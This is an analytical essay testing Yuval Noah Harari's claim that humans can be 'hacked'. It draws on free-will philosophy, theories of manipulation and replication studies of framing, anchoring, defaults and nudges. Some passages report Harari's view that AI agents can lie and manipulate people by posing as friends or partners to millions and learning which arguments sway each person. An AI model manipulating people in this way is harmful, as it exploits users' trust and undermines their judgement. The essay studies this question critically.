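# Whether human cognition can be hacked, and what that means for AI influence on people

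## What does Harari mean by hacking a human?

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian whose books, including *Sapiens*, *Homo Deus* and *Nexus*, have sold more than 50 million copies. In speeches and interviews since 2018, he has argued that human beings are "hackable animals". He means that anyone with enough biological knowledge, computing power and data about a person can predict, and then steer, what that person feels and chooses. The word comes from computer security, where a hacker gets a machine to do something its owner never allowed. Applied to people, the idea connects fields of research that developed separately, namely the psychology of judgement and emotion, the study of advertising and propaganda, and more recent experiments that test whether AI systems can change what people believe or do.

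Harari is neither a psychologist nor a computer scientist, and he makes the claim to general audiences, in terms too imprecise to test. He has also changed the claim as the technology changed, and whether it is true depends a good deal on the version.

### The definition and the equation

In a 2018 WIRED conversation, Harari said that hacking a human being means understanding what happens in the person's body, brain and mind, and so being able to predict the person. Whoever can predict people can then manipulate them, control them and eventually replace them by making their decisions for them. In his example, Coca-Cola might learn from someone's behaviour about a desire that the person has not yet recognised, and choose its advertising to suit.

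Harari said a hacker does not need to know a person perfectly, only better than the average person knows himself or herself, and most people know themselves rather badly. He applied a similar test to advice in Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, an interview from the same year. He said people will come to follow an algorithm's recommendations about what to study or whom to marry if those recommendations are better on average than human decisions, even if they are imperfect.

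This threshold is less helpful than it looks, because knowing someone better than they know themselves is neither necessary nor sufficient for steering them. A swindler does not know his victim better than she knows herself, but he can steer her by knowing one useful thing, perhaps that she is lonely. A doctor may know far more than a patient about the patient's liver and still fail to get him to stop drinking. The Coca-Cola example supports a narrower point, that a person can hardly guard against the use of a desire he does not know he has.

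Two years later, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Harari (2020) turned the claim into a formula. In *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, he offered B x C x D = AHH as perhaps the defining equation of the century, where B is biological knowledge, C is computing power, D is data, and AHH is the ability to hack humans. The World Economic Forum's *'The US should be proud of Huawei,' hackable humans* reports that he gave the same three ingredients when someone on a panel at that meeting asked how one hacks a human being.

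Because Harari multiplies the three factors, the product is close to zero if any one of them is, even when the others are large. As an illustration, if each factor is scored from 0 to 1 and all three are at 0.9, the product is about 0.73. If data then falls to 0.01, the product drops to about 0.008, some ninety times less. If the factors were added instead, the same fall would reduce the total by only about a third. Harari argued that the dictatorships of the twentieth century fell short because, although the Gestapo and the KGB wanted to know everyone's mind, nobody then understood biology well enough, or had the computing power and data, to hack millions of people. A hopeful implication, which he did not draw out in the speech, is that a society could keep the whole product small by keeping any one factor small, for example by strictly limiting who may collect personal data.

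Harari's equation expresses a hunch that all three ingredients are necessary. It isn't an equation in the scientific sense, because he gave no units and no way to measure any of the terms, and nothing shows that the factors multiply. His own later argument also casts doubt on the hunch.

### From sensors to conversation

In Harari's early version of the idea, the hacker reads a person's emotions from their body. He told Nautilus that emotions are biochemical processes, so a system that monitors the heart, the brain and blood pressure could diagnose anger as a doctor diagnoses flu. It could rate the anger 6.8 on a scale of 1 to 10 even while the person sincerely denied being angry. At Davos he imagined North Korea in twenty years, with everyone wearing a biometric bracelet. If a citizen claps and smiles at the leader's speech but the bracelet detects anger, the citizen is in the gulag the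 next day.

In that story, the state reads people and controls them through the threat of prison, without changing anyone's mind. A second example from the 2018 interview comes closer to steering people. Harari thought Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to aim advertising at voters, had hacked humans because it learned their existing hatreds, fears and biases. He described two neighbours, one hostile to immigrants and the other convinced that opponents of immigration are fascists. The first receives a false story about a crime by immigrants, the second receives one about right-wing killers, and each believes the story that fits their existing views. This example involves no sensors, and Harari gave no figures for how many people such stories influenced or by how much.

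By 2023, Harari's argument hardly involved sensors. The public was now using ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model. Such a model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and hold a conversation. In *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, an essay for The Economist, Harari described language as the operating system of civilisation, which people use to create laws, money and gods. In his view, a machine with command of language would therefore have access to all of them.

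Harari (2023) argued in an April talk, *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, that manipulating people doesn't require implanting chips in their brains, since prophets, poets and politicians have done it with words for thousands of years. (Social media posts attributed the remark to an adviser to the founder of the World Economic Forum; the fact-checker Ankita Kulkarni found that Harari holds no office there and that the posts misrepresented him.) The longer someone argues with a bot, the more its operator can learn about how to word the next message, while the person has no hope of persuading the bot.

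The prophets and poets are hard to fit into the equation B x C x D. They had no neuroscience and no computers, so on a strict reading they should not have been able to hack anyone. Either B has to mean any working knowledge of what moves people, including a preacher's, or the formula covers only machines reading bodies. Harari has not said which. The broader reading is more charitable, but it makes the claim less novel, because AI would then be doing something people have long done.

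In the same talk, Harari argued that AI would add intimacy, with chatbots competing for people's attachment as social media had competed for their attention. He was already warning in 2023 that AI could mass-produce intimacy. His evidence was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who declared in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Google dismissed him. Harari asked what else a chatbot could lead people to do if it could lead a man to risk a well-paid job. The case is weaker evidence than his question implies, because it concerns one person and nobody had set LaMDA the goal of getting Lemoine to speak out. It shows that talking with a machine can strongly affect someone, but not that anyone can choose the effect in advance.

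Harari's 2026 statements keep the theme of intimacy, but the hacker is now AI itself. In 2020 the danger was a corporation or a tyrant with a powerful instrument. At Davos in January 2026, in a session covered by Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he described AI as an agent that can learn, decide, lie and manipulate without a human directing each step. He compared it to a knife that can itself decide whether to cut salad or commit murder. He made the same distinction between agent and tool in July, in Jiménez Barca's interview for El País, *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). By October, in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he predicted that AI would take over everything made of words.

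Harari also began to explain in more detail how such an agent would gain influence over people. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, reports that he told The Economist that one AI system could be a friend, confidant, adviser or romantic partner to millions of people at once, and learn what each person likes and fears and which arguments work on them. LiFO's *Ο Γιουβάλ Νώε Χαράρι προειδοποιεί*, a Greek report on the El País interview, says he finds this worse than propaganda because a friend persuades more easily than an advertisement, and manipulation by a friend would feel like being cared for. The Economist's own write-up, carried by Hindustan Times as *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, emphasizes that he expects people to shift their trust from one another to machines.

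### An objection to the science

The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan attacked Harari's whole body of work in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022). Her main objection on hacking is that nobody can infer an emotion from bodily signals without knowing the context. An old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can all make the heart beat harder. More sensors do not solve this problem. Neither do cameras trained on the face, because facial movements carry no fixed emotional meaning, as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues. Narayanan also accuses Harari of presenting speculation as certainty, which she thinks does harm. People who believe that an algorithm knows them better than they know themselves will defer to it, for example when it rates them as unemployable or a security risk, and the firms that sell surveillance profit from that belief.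 Harari can answer some of this. He called one version of the bracelet a thought experiment, and he told his Davos audience that he was describing possibilities, not prophesying. His threshold for hacking requires only better-than-average guesses, which imperfect signals might support. Her argument about heartbeats and faces also leaves largely untouched his later version, in which people simply tell a chatbot what they feel. And she does not dispute that data gives some leverage over people, since she herself holds that Google, Facebook and others use what they observe to influence behaviour for profit. But this defence is only partial, because in the same Davos speech Harari also stated flatly that humans are now hackable animals and that some corporations and governments would soon be able to hack everybody systematically. Her objection still stands against the idea of reading emotions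 from the body, which is the part of the claim he made most concrete.

### What a hack is, in a machine and in a person

The metaphor comes from computing, where a hack has fairly definite parts. Suppose an online shop's website passes whatever a visitor types in the search box straight to the database. The *vulnerability* is that the database cannot distinguish a search term from a command. The *exploit* is a line of text that takes advantage of this, for instance by making the database list every customer's password. The attack has high *reliability*, since the same line works every time, on every shop with the same software, until someone fixes the fault. It also *bypasses permission*, because the owner only allowed visitors to search the catalogue.

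People certainly have something like vulnerabilities. They rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually give a good enough answer with little effort. One shortcut is to treat something that is running out as worth having, which is often sensible because other buyers may have good reasons for buying it. When a shortcut leads people away from a stated standard of good judgement in a systematic, predictable direction, psychologists call this a cognitive bias. The standard has to be stated because a choice is a mistake only relative to some idea of the right choice.

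A shop uses an exploit when it writes "only two left" beside a product it has a warehouse full of. But the comparison with hacking software is limited, because people respond differently to the same trick. Some customers hurry to buy, many ignore the notice, and a few leave in annoyance. A fault in one copy of a program is present in every identical copy, whereas people differ from one another and change over time. Someone who has seen the notice on every page for a month no longer believes it. People also learn to resist tricks by noticing that somebody has fooled them, though they do so unevenly.

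Permission is the hardest part of hacking to apply to people, because a mind has no password. The nearest equivalent is the person's own judgement. Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change a belief or behaviour through communication, fair or unfair. A notice saying that only two items are left gives a customer a reason she can weigh, if it is true. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. A false notice is manipulation because it gives her false information to reason from. Some of what Harari describes doesn't bypass a person's judgement. In one of his examples, a driver follows Google Maps for years and forgets the streets, but he has handed over the decision willingly. That may be a loss, but it becomes something like a hack only if the route serves an end that the driver doesn't know about and would have refused.

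The comparison yields two meanings of "hacking a human". In the *weak sense*, it means using a predictable feature of the human mind to shift the odds of a belief or choice, which requires only a vulnerability and an exploit. In the *strong sense*, it means reliably making a particular person adopt a belief or perform an act that the hacker has chosen, whatever that person's own judgement. The strong sense adds reliability and the bypassing of permission, and it is what "hacking" suggests to anyone who thinks of computers.

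People have always been hackable in the weak sense, by shopkeepers as much as by prophets, and the open questions are how much, by what means and by whom. The claim would be new and alarming in the strong sense. Harari switches between the two senses without saying so. His remarks about Cambridge Analytica support the weak sense at most, while his remarks at Davos about controlling a country through data, with no need for soldiers, require something close to the strong one. No amount of evidence for the weak sense establishes the strong sense. But small shifts can have large results without anyone controlling a single voter. A message that moves the vote by one percentage point in an electorate of ten million moves 100,000 votes, which is enough to change the outcome of many elections.

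### Four claims to test

Harari describes a sequence of understanding, predicting, manipulating and controlling millions of people. This involves at least four separate claims, and each can be true even if the next is false.

The claim about *reading* is that a machine can find out what a person is like, what they feel or what they will do. Researchers test it by comparing the machine's guesses with an independent record, such as a questionnaire or the person's later behaviour. They usually report the match as a correlation, a number between -1 and 1 that measures how closely two things rise and fall together. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relation between them, and 1 means each can be predicted exactly from the other. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the differences between people (0.5 squared). Even an accurate reading doesn't give the machine control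 over the person, just as astronomers can predict an eclipse but can't move the moon.

The claim that people have *levers*, meaning inputs that change what they believe or do, is a causal claim, so correlation cannot settle it. If people who talk to a chatbot about a policy end up liking the policy more, they may have been leaning that way already. A randomised experiment addresses this problem by assigning people to the conversation by chance. With enough people, the groups start out alike in nearly every respect, so a clear difference afterwards must come from the conversation.

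Suppose 1,000 people take part in an experiment. Half discuss a tax proposal with a chatbot that argues for it, and the other half chat about cooking. Everyone then rates the proposal from 0 to 100. The tax group averages 58 and the cooking group 50, so the effect is 8 percentage points (pp), the unit for differences between percentages or on a 0 to 100 scale. To compare this with experiments that use other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 25, the standardised effect, written d, is 8/25, or 0.32. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the tax group would rate the proposal higher than a random person from the cooking group about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the chatbot had no effect. This would count as hacking in the weak sense, but it is far from reliable control over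 a person's opinion.

An average shift of 8 points could also mean either that everyone shifted by 8 or that one person in five shifted by 40 and the others not at all. We can't tell which from a single comparison of averages, and the difference matters for the strong sense.

*Steering* requires that the operator can choose an outcome and that the system can bring people to it, preferably adjusting its approach as they respond. A film that makes audiences cry has a lever on them but doesn't steer them toward any particular outcome, and the same is true of LaMDA's effect on Lemoine. A fair test also assigns the target outcome at random, so that the same system argues for the tax with some people and against it with others, and then checks whether opinions move in both directions.

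The last claim concerns *scale*. A swindler can work on only a few victims at a time, whereas a company with a persuasive chatbot can hold another million conversations at little cost beyond computing. But the chatbot may not persuade everyone it reaches. An effect found in an experiment that pays participants to sit through the whole conversation may shrink among people who are free to close the window, and it may fade within weeks. Rivals can also buy the same technology. Harari himself foresees AI systems fighting one another for people's affections, and if they pull people in opposite directions, part of their influence will cancel out.

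## Does being hackable mean having no free will?

When Harari calls people hackable, he almost always adds that free will is a myth. He presents the two claims as a single discovery and draws from them the warning that people who believe in their own free will are the easiest to manipulate. Philosophers usually define free will as the kind of control people need over their actions to be responsible for them, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this definition. Harari doesn't define it. The following outline of his argument draws on his interview with Nautilus, his *A Future Without Free Will* (a set of excerpts from his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*), and the WIRED conversation, Thompson's *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself* (2018).

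1. People choose according to their desires and feelings, and every natural process that could produce a desire is deterministic, random or a mixture of the two.
2. Nobody chooses these desires. Nature and culture shape them in ways that individuals neither understand nor control.
3. A will is free only if the person chose the desires behind it.
4. So nobody has free will.
5. An outsider who understands what produces a person's desires can predict that person's choices and usually manipulate them.
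6. People who believe in free will think this is impossible, so they don't ask who put a desire in their heads, and they become easy prey.

Harari's denial of free will depends on a premise he never states, that a free will must choose its own desires. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether that premise is true.

### Are all choices caused?

A process is deterministic if the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Neuroscience hasn't shown that human decisions are deterministic. In a 2008 experiment, Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, several seconds before the person reported deciding. They were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fischborn sets out two reasons why such results can't settle whether decisions are deterministic. Eddy Nahmias points out that they don't show that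 earlier events made a decision inevitable, and Adina Roskies argues that a brain could look deterministic at one level of description and not at another.

Harari can accept all this, because he allows for randomness and says that randomness isn't freedom either. An argument from the philosopher Derk Pereboom supports him. Suppose a woman finds a wallet, and her moral reasons for returning it exactly balance her selfish reasons for keeping it. If those reasons leave the outcome open, and nothing else about her settles it, then she doesn't control what happens. According to Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Pereboom grants that being able to cause a decision without anything causing her to do so might give her control, but he thinks this idea conflicts with our best physics.

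Some serious philosophers therefore agree with Harari. But he tells Nautilus that science has found free will to be a myth, when he is relying on an argument that depends on a disputed definition. Zangwill (2024), in *Yuval Harari on Human Rights and Biology*, objects to a sentence in *Sapiens* that reports scientists as increasingly arguing that hormones, genes and synapses determine behaviour "rather than" free will. By writing "rather than", Harari assumes what he needs to prove, since free will might consist of the activity of synapses. On Zangwill's view, people act freely when they reason about what to do and act on the result, and biology has not shown that they never do so.

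### How a caused choice could be free

Zangwill's suggestion is a form of compatibilism, the view that a choice can be both caused and free. Harry Frankfurt gave one version in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He imagined two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wishes it would not move him to act, while the other is glad to have it. Both take the drug, but only the second is moved by a desire he wants to be moved by. Frankfurt thought that acting freely depends on this kind of agreement between a person and his desires, and not on where the desires came from.

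John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offered a different test in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). The process that produced an action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. A woman who buys a coat because it is warm and cheap, but would have put it back if she had noticed a tear in the lining, passes the first part of the test. A compulsive shopper who would have bought it despite the tear may not.

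Neither view requires people to choose their desires, and it's hard to see how anyone could. To choose a desire for a reason, I would need another desire to guide the choice, and I would have to have chosen that one too, and so on without end. Incompatibilists, who think a caused choice can't be free, may reply that freedom is therefore impossible, while compatibilists conclude that freedom doesn't require choosing our desires.

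Harari's Coca-Cola example shows the difference. A man buys the drink because an advertisement exploited an attraction he hadn't recognised in himself. Harari says the man thinks he chose freely but was in fact hacked. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, if he would have bought Pepsi had it been a little cheaper, he was still responding to reasons, and the advertisement only made him more inclined to buy Coca-Cola. He could then have been hacked in the weak sense and still have chosen freely.

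### The case of Professor Plum

Pereboom answers the compatibilists with four stories in which Professor Plum kills a woman named White for selfish reasons. In all four, Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions. He accepts the desire that moves him, he would have refrained if his reasons had been different in certain ways, and he sometimes acts morally.

In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know it will lead him to decide to kill White, which he wouldn't otherwise have done. In Case 2, neuroscientists program Plum in advance to reason and act this way. In Case 3, there are no neuroscientists, but Plum grows up in a selfish society that gives him the same tendencies. In Case 4, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and ordinary causes produce the same tendencies and the same killing.

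Most readers feel that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. Pereboom then argues that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make Plum responsible. It doesn't seem to matter whether the scientists acted today or years ago, or whether Plum's character came from scientists or from a society. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either, and neither is anyone else whose choices have causes beyond their control.

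In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom imagines the scientists calculating that 15 units of selfishness are just enough to guarantee that Plum kills White today, and adding exactly 15. If Plum had just heard about a pay rise, it would have taken 16, so with 15 he would have spared White. So the button doesn't give Plum an irresistible urge. His reasoning still responds to circumstances, and the scientists have worked out what it will do in these ones. This is close to a perfect hack in the strong sense, because the scientists reliably produce the act they want through Plum's own deliberation.

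Philosophers divide the replies into soft-line and hard-line ones. A soft-line reply accepts that the manipulated Plum isn't responsible and looks for a difference between him and ordinary people. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that direct interference stops Plum from acting intentionally at all. Fischer has suggested that the reasoning in Case 1 isn't really Plum's own. Pereboom answers that a bad smell or a home team's defeat can also make people behave worse, and nobody says their reasoning then belongs to someone else.

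Opponents can usually answer a soft-line reply by inventing a new victim who has whatever Plum lacked, as De Marco and Cyr (2024) explain in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. In Alfred Mele's example, a goddess creates a fertilised egg, knowing that the person it becomes will perform a particular act thirty years later. She does all her work before he has a mind, so she never interferes with it.

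In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, Michael McKenna defends a hard-line reply, on which Plum can be responsible even when the scientists press the button. He reads the four cases in reverse. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum of Case 4 is responsible, so she should suspend judgement. If no step between the cases makes a difference, she should also suspend judgement about the Plum with the scientists. To make this easier to accept, McKenna points to people who are radically changed by parenthood or religious conversion in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. We usually still hold them responsible for what they do afterwards.

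A person can reason along the chain of cases equally well from either end, so the conclusion depends on which end they find more certain. Pereboom concedes that his argument "is not rationally coercive" and that a compatibilist with different intuitions isn't being irrational. I don't think Harari can treat the question as closed when Pereboom, one of the ablest defenders of the same conclusion, does not.

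### Hacking under either view

Whether outsiders can steer people doesn't depend on who is right about Plum. If the compatibilists are right, free choices respond to reasons, so anyone who controls or fakes the reasons that reach a person has a way to steer that person's choices. If nobody has free will, it still doesn't follow that anyone can be hacked. The weather has no free will, and nobody can make it rain on a chosen day three months from now. A mind could likewise have causes for everything it does and still be too complicated for an outsider to read or control.

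Hackers could also manipulate choices that nothing determines. De Marco and Cyr describe a case adapted from Mele, in which manipulators give a gentle woman named Paru the values of a killer. Nothing determines which of her twin neighbours she will decide to kill, or whether she will faint before deciding. She decides to kill one of them, and many people would still hesitate to hold her responsible. Real indeterminism would prevent a hacker from guaranteeing an outcome, but most hackers would need only a high chance of success, such as 95%.

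Harari partly separates being hackable from lacking free will. In *A Future Without Free Will*, he says that it used to be reasonable, for all practical purposes, to claim free will, because no outsider could see the forces that shaped a person's desires. But if having causes makes a will unfree, it was already unfree when the KGB was spying on people, and new technology can't make it less free, though it can change how much other people shape it. Fischer distinguishes responsibility from autonomy, or governing oneself, and thinks that a manipulated person may lack autonomy and still be responsible for what he does. Much of what worries Harari, such as the possibility that someone's fears are serving Vladimir Putin, is a loss of autonomy in this sense.

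### Are believers in free will easier to manipulate?

This part of Harari's argument is a prediction about psychology, and he offers no data for it. Researchers have mostly tested a different worry, that people behave worse when they stop believing in free will. In *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008), Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had 30 students read either a passage calling free will an illusion or a neutral passage. The students then did mental arithmetic on a computer that displayed each answer unless they pressed a key, supposedly because of a glitch. Those who had read the passage against free will cheated more.

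The result has not held up. Buttrick and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with 621 people and found no difference in cheating. In 2022 Oliver Genschow and colleagues pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*. Reading arguments against free will weakened people's belief in it, but the team found no evidence that this changed people's behavior.

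The experiment closest to Harari's claim is evidence against it. In *Determined to Conform* (2013), Jessica Alquist and colleagues reported that people led to doubt free will went along more with other people's opinions. I would put little weight on this finding, given what happened to the cheating result. The null results don't refute Harari either, because reading a short passage is a weak substitute for a lifelong conviction.

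His warning is more plausible when applied to people who think that manipulation works only on others. Brad Sagarin and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught people to spot advertisements that misuse authority figures, for example by having an actor endorse a product he knows nothing about. The training worked best when the researchers first showed participants that such an advertisement had fooled them. But people can believe in free will without thinking they are immune to influence; someone may consider her choices free and still know that she buys more when she shops hungry.

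Awareness also doesn't always protect people from influence. In the WIRED conversation, Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, told Thompson that flattery feels good even when the listener knows it is made up. Similarly, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset will recoil from a cliff that she knows isn't there.

### What makes manipulation wrong if every choice has causes

If all choices have causes, an honest salesman and a swindler both cause their customers to buy, and Harari's argument gives no reason to object to one more than the other. An objection to the swindler has to rest on how he makes the sale. Someone who denies free will can still make that objection. Pereboom thinks that nobody deserves blame in the most basic sense, but that we can still judge some conduct bad and urge people to stop.

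Suppose an online shop offers a mattress for £400 and shows a ten-minute countdown to the end of the offer. The deadline is fake, and when the countdown reaches zero, it restarts and the price stays the same. A customer who had meant to look at other shops buys the mattress at once.

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. For example, a shop might show a customer a clock counting down to a deadline it invented to hurry her. She can see the clock but doesn't know that the deadline is invented, and the shop exploits her tendency to act quickly when she might lose something. Secrecy also separates manipulation from coercion, since a person who gives in to a threat knows that someone is forcing her. The definition fits less well when a customer realises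 that the clock is fake and still feels hurried, because the trick works even though nothing is hidden from her any longer.

Robert Noggle's account, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), fits the customer's case better. He holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from the standards the manipulator considers proper for them. The shop wants the customer to believe in a deadline that it knows doesn't exist, and to feel an urgency that the facts don't justify. If she sees through the lie but still feels the urgency, the shop has manipulated her through her feelings.

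Cass Sunstein argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. The clock is manipulative by this definition because it pushes the customer to buy before she has compared prices. It would be manipulative even if the shop had no clear idea of what its customers ought to believe or feel, and had kept the clock only because sales went up.

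The accounts disagree more if the deadline is real but lasts only sixty seconds, and the shop says so. Nothing is hidden, so Susser and colleagues would struggle to call it manipulation. Noggle's account also gives little reason to call it that, because the customer's belief is true and her hurry fits the facts. Sunstein can still object that a minute is too short to think about spending £400, though his definition sets no minimum for how much reflection is enough.

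## How strongly do cognitive biases move people's decisions?

Psychologists and economists have tested hundreds of techniques that, like a fake countdown clock, are meant to change what people do. The effects they measured ranged from very large to none at all. Three well-studied biases, framing, anchoring and the pull of defaults, show how large an effect can get under favourable conditions.

### Framing

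People often choose differently between the same options when the wording changes, which is called a framing effect. In the standard example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read the same outcomes described as deaths.

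| Version | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will: 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two certain options are the same programme. The two gambles are also the same, since "all saved" means "nobody dies". Each gamble saves 200 people on average (1/3 × 600), exactly as many as the certain option. Someone may reasonably prefer certainty, or prefer the gamble, but the change of wording gives her no reason to switch. (A reader who took "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200" would have a reason, though the problem describes the estimates as exact.)

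Support for the certain option fell 50 percentage points, from 72% in the first version to 22% in the second. Each student saw only one version, so nobody knows which of them would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, between 50% and 72% of people would choose the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Even this famous effect would therefore fail to move at least 28% of people from the certain option to the gamble.

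Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. When the options are described in terms of people saved, the reference point is 600 dead. Saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which makes the certain option attractive. When the options are described in terms of deaths, the reference point is nobody dead, and 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so people gamble to avoid them.

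### Anchoring and defaults

An anchor is a number that pulls people's estimates towards it. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, by Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, reports a replication of a 1995 experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman in which participants estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest. They first said whether the quantity was more or less than a figure that was plainly too high or too low, and then gave their own estimate. Those who had seen the high figure guessed higher. One explanation is that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, and another is that the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. Some people may also take the number as a hint from someone who knows the answer, which is reasonable if they have no idea themselves.

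A default is what happens if a person does nothing. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% who stayed donors when the default was to donate. In a third group, which had no default and had to choose, 79% agreed to donate. Keeping the default saves effort, and people may also take it as advice or feel that changing it means giving something up.

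People in the third group, who were simply asked to choose, agreed to be donors at almost the same rate as people whose default was to donate. When the default was not to donate, about 37 fewer people in 100 ended up as donors. A default can therefore work against what most people would choose if they had to think about it. But these choices were hypothetical, and many people had never made up their minds about donation.

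### What survived replication

The classic experiments were mostly small, and many published results in psychology have disappeared when other researchers repeated the study. In the first Many Labs project, published in 2014, Klein and colleagues tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, using the same materials in each, and reported that ten replicated consistently. The table gives some of the results as standardised effects (d), with the share of samples in which the effect was statistically significant in the expected direction. A statistically significant result is one so large that chance alone would seldom produce it.

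| Effect | Original d | Replication d | Significant samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% |
| "Forbid" versus "not allow" | 0.65 | 1.96 | 97% |
| Gain and loss framing | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Sunk costs | 0.23 | 0.27 | 50% |
| Flag priming | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |
| Money priming | 0.80 | -0.02 | 3% |

The anchoring effect was larger than in the original study, although the two figures aren't exactly comparable because the designs differed. If estimates followed a bell curve, a d of 2.42 would mean that a random person given the high anchor guessed higher than a random person given the low one about 96% of the time. The second row concerns question wording. In a 1941 survey, 62% of Americans said their country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. The effect in the disease problem was about half as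 strong as in the original. Klein and colleagues' test statistic implies a gap of roughly 29 percentage points at most between the two wordings, rather than 50. Sunk costs are money already spent that can't be recovered, and people were slightly more willing to sit through a freezing football match if they had paid for the ticket.

The two failures were tests of social priming, the idea that a passing cue can change people's attitudes without their noticing. In the original flag experiment, Americans estimated the time of day in photographs, and those who saw an American flag in two of the photographs then gave more conservative answers to political questions. In the other original experiment, a faint picture of hundred-dollar bills behind a questionnaire made people more approving of their society. Neither effect appeared in the replication. The original results were already uncertain, since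 the margin of error around the flag effect ran from 0.01 to 0.99.

These failures bear directly on Harari's claim. If a flag in the corner of a photograph could shift someone's politics, that would be much like a hack, because she wouldn't notice the flag and it would give her nothing to weigh. The more reliable effects work through numbers and words that people read and think about, even if badly. The two failed experiments remove two of the more striking examples of hidden influence, though they can't rule out all of it.

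*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) had a lower success rate than the first project. It repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories, and 15 of the findings (54%) were significant in the original direction. Neither project chose its effects at random, so the success rates are weak evidence about psychology as a whole. In the first project, the size of a result depended far more on which effect researchers tested than on where they tested it, so an operator who can use a bias to influence people in Florida can probably use it in Prague too.

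### The dispute over nudges

Research on nudges comes closer than laboratory questions to everyday decisions, such as those about pensions or lunch. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for instance by switching the default or sending a reminder, without forbidding any option or changing prices much. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications, covering more than two million people, and found an average effect size of d = 0.43. The paper reports that nudges were especially effective on food choices and that the literature was moderately biased towards positive results.

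Within months, other researchers had reanalysed the same data and argued that this bias accounted for nearly all of the effect. To see how it could, suppose a nudge does nothing, and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. The standard error of d, its typical chance variation, is then about 0.2, so a result has to reach about 0.39 (1.96 × 0.2) to count as significant. A few teams will reach that by chance. If journals print only those results, every published study of this useless nudge will report an effect of 0.39 or more. Larger studies vary less by chance and can reach significance with smaller effects, so one sign of this bias is that the smallest studies report the biggest effects.

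*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) combined two kinds of model to correct for that bias. Selection models estimate how much less often unwelcome results are published and give more weight to those that are. The other models use the trend in results from small studies to large ones to estimate what a study with no chance error would have found. After the correction, the average effect size of nudges fell from 0.43 to 0.04, and the average for nudges that supply information fell from 0.25 to zero.

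"No evidence" in that title means only that, for nudges overall, the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the average effect was 0.11, with weak evidence that it differed from zero. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, such as defaults, the estimated effect was 0.12 or 0.23 depending on the analysis, and the evidence was inconclusive.

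Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections for publication bias and got averages between -0.01 and 0.08. They stress how much the effects vary. If publication bias is severe, 95% of the effects would lie within about 1.00 of an average of 0.08, so some nudges would work very well and others would backfire. They are generally pessimistic about nudges, with defaults as the main exception.

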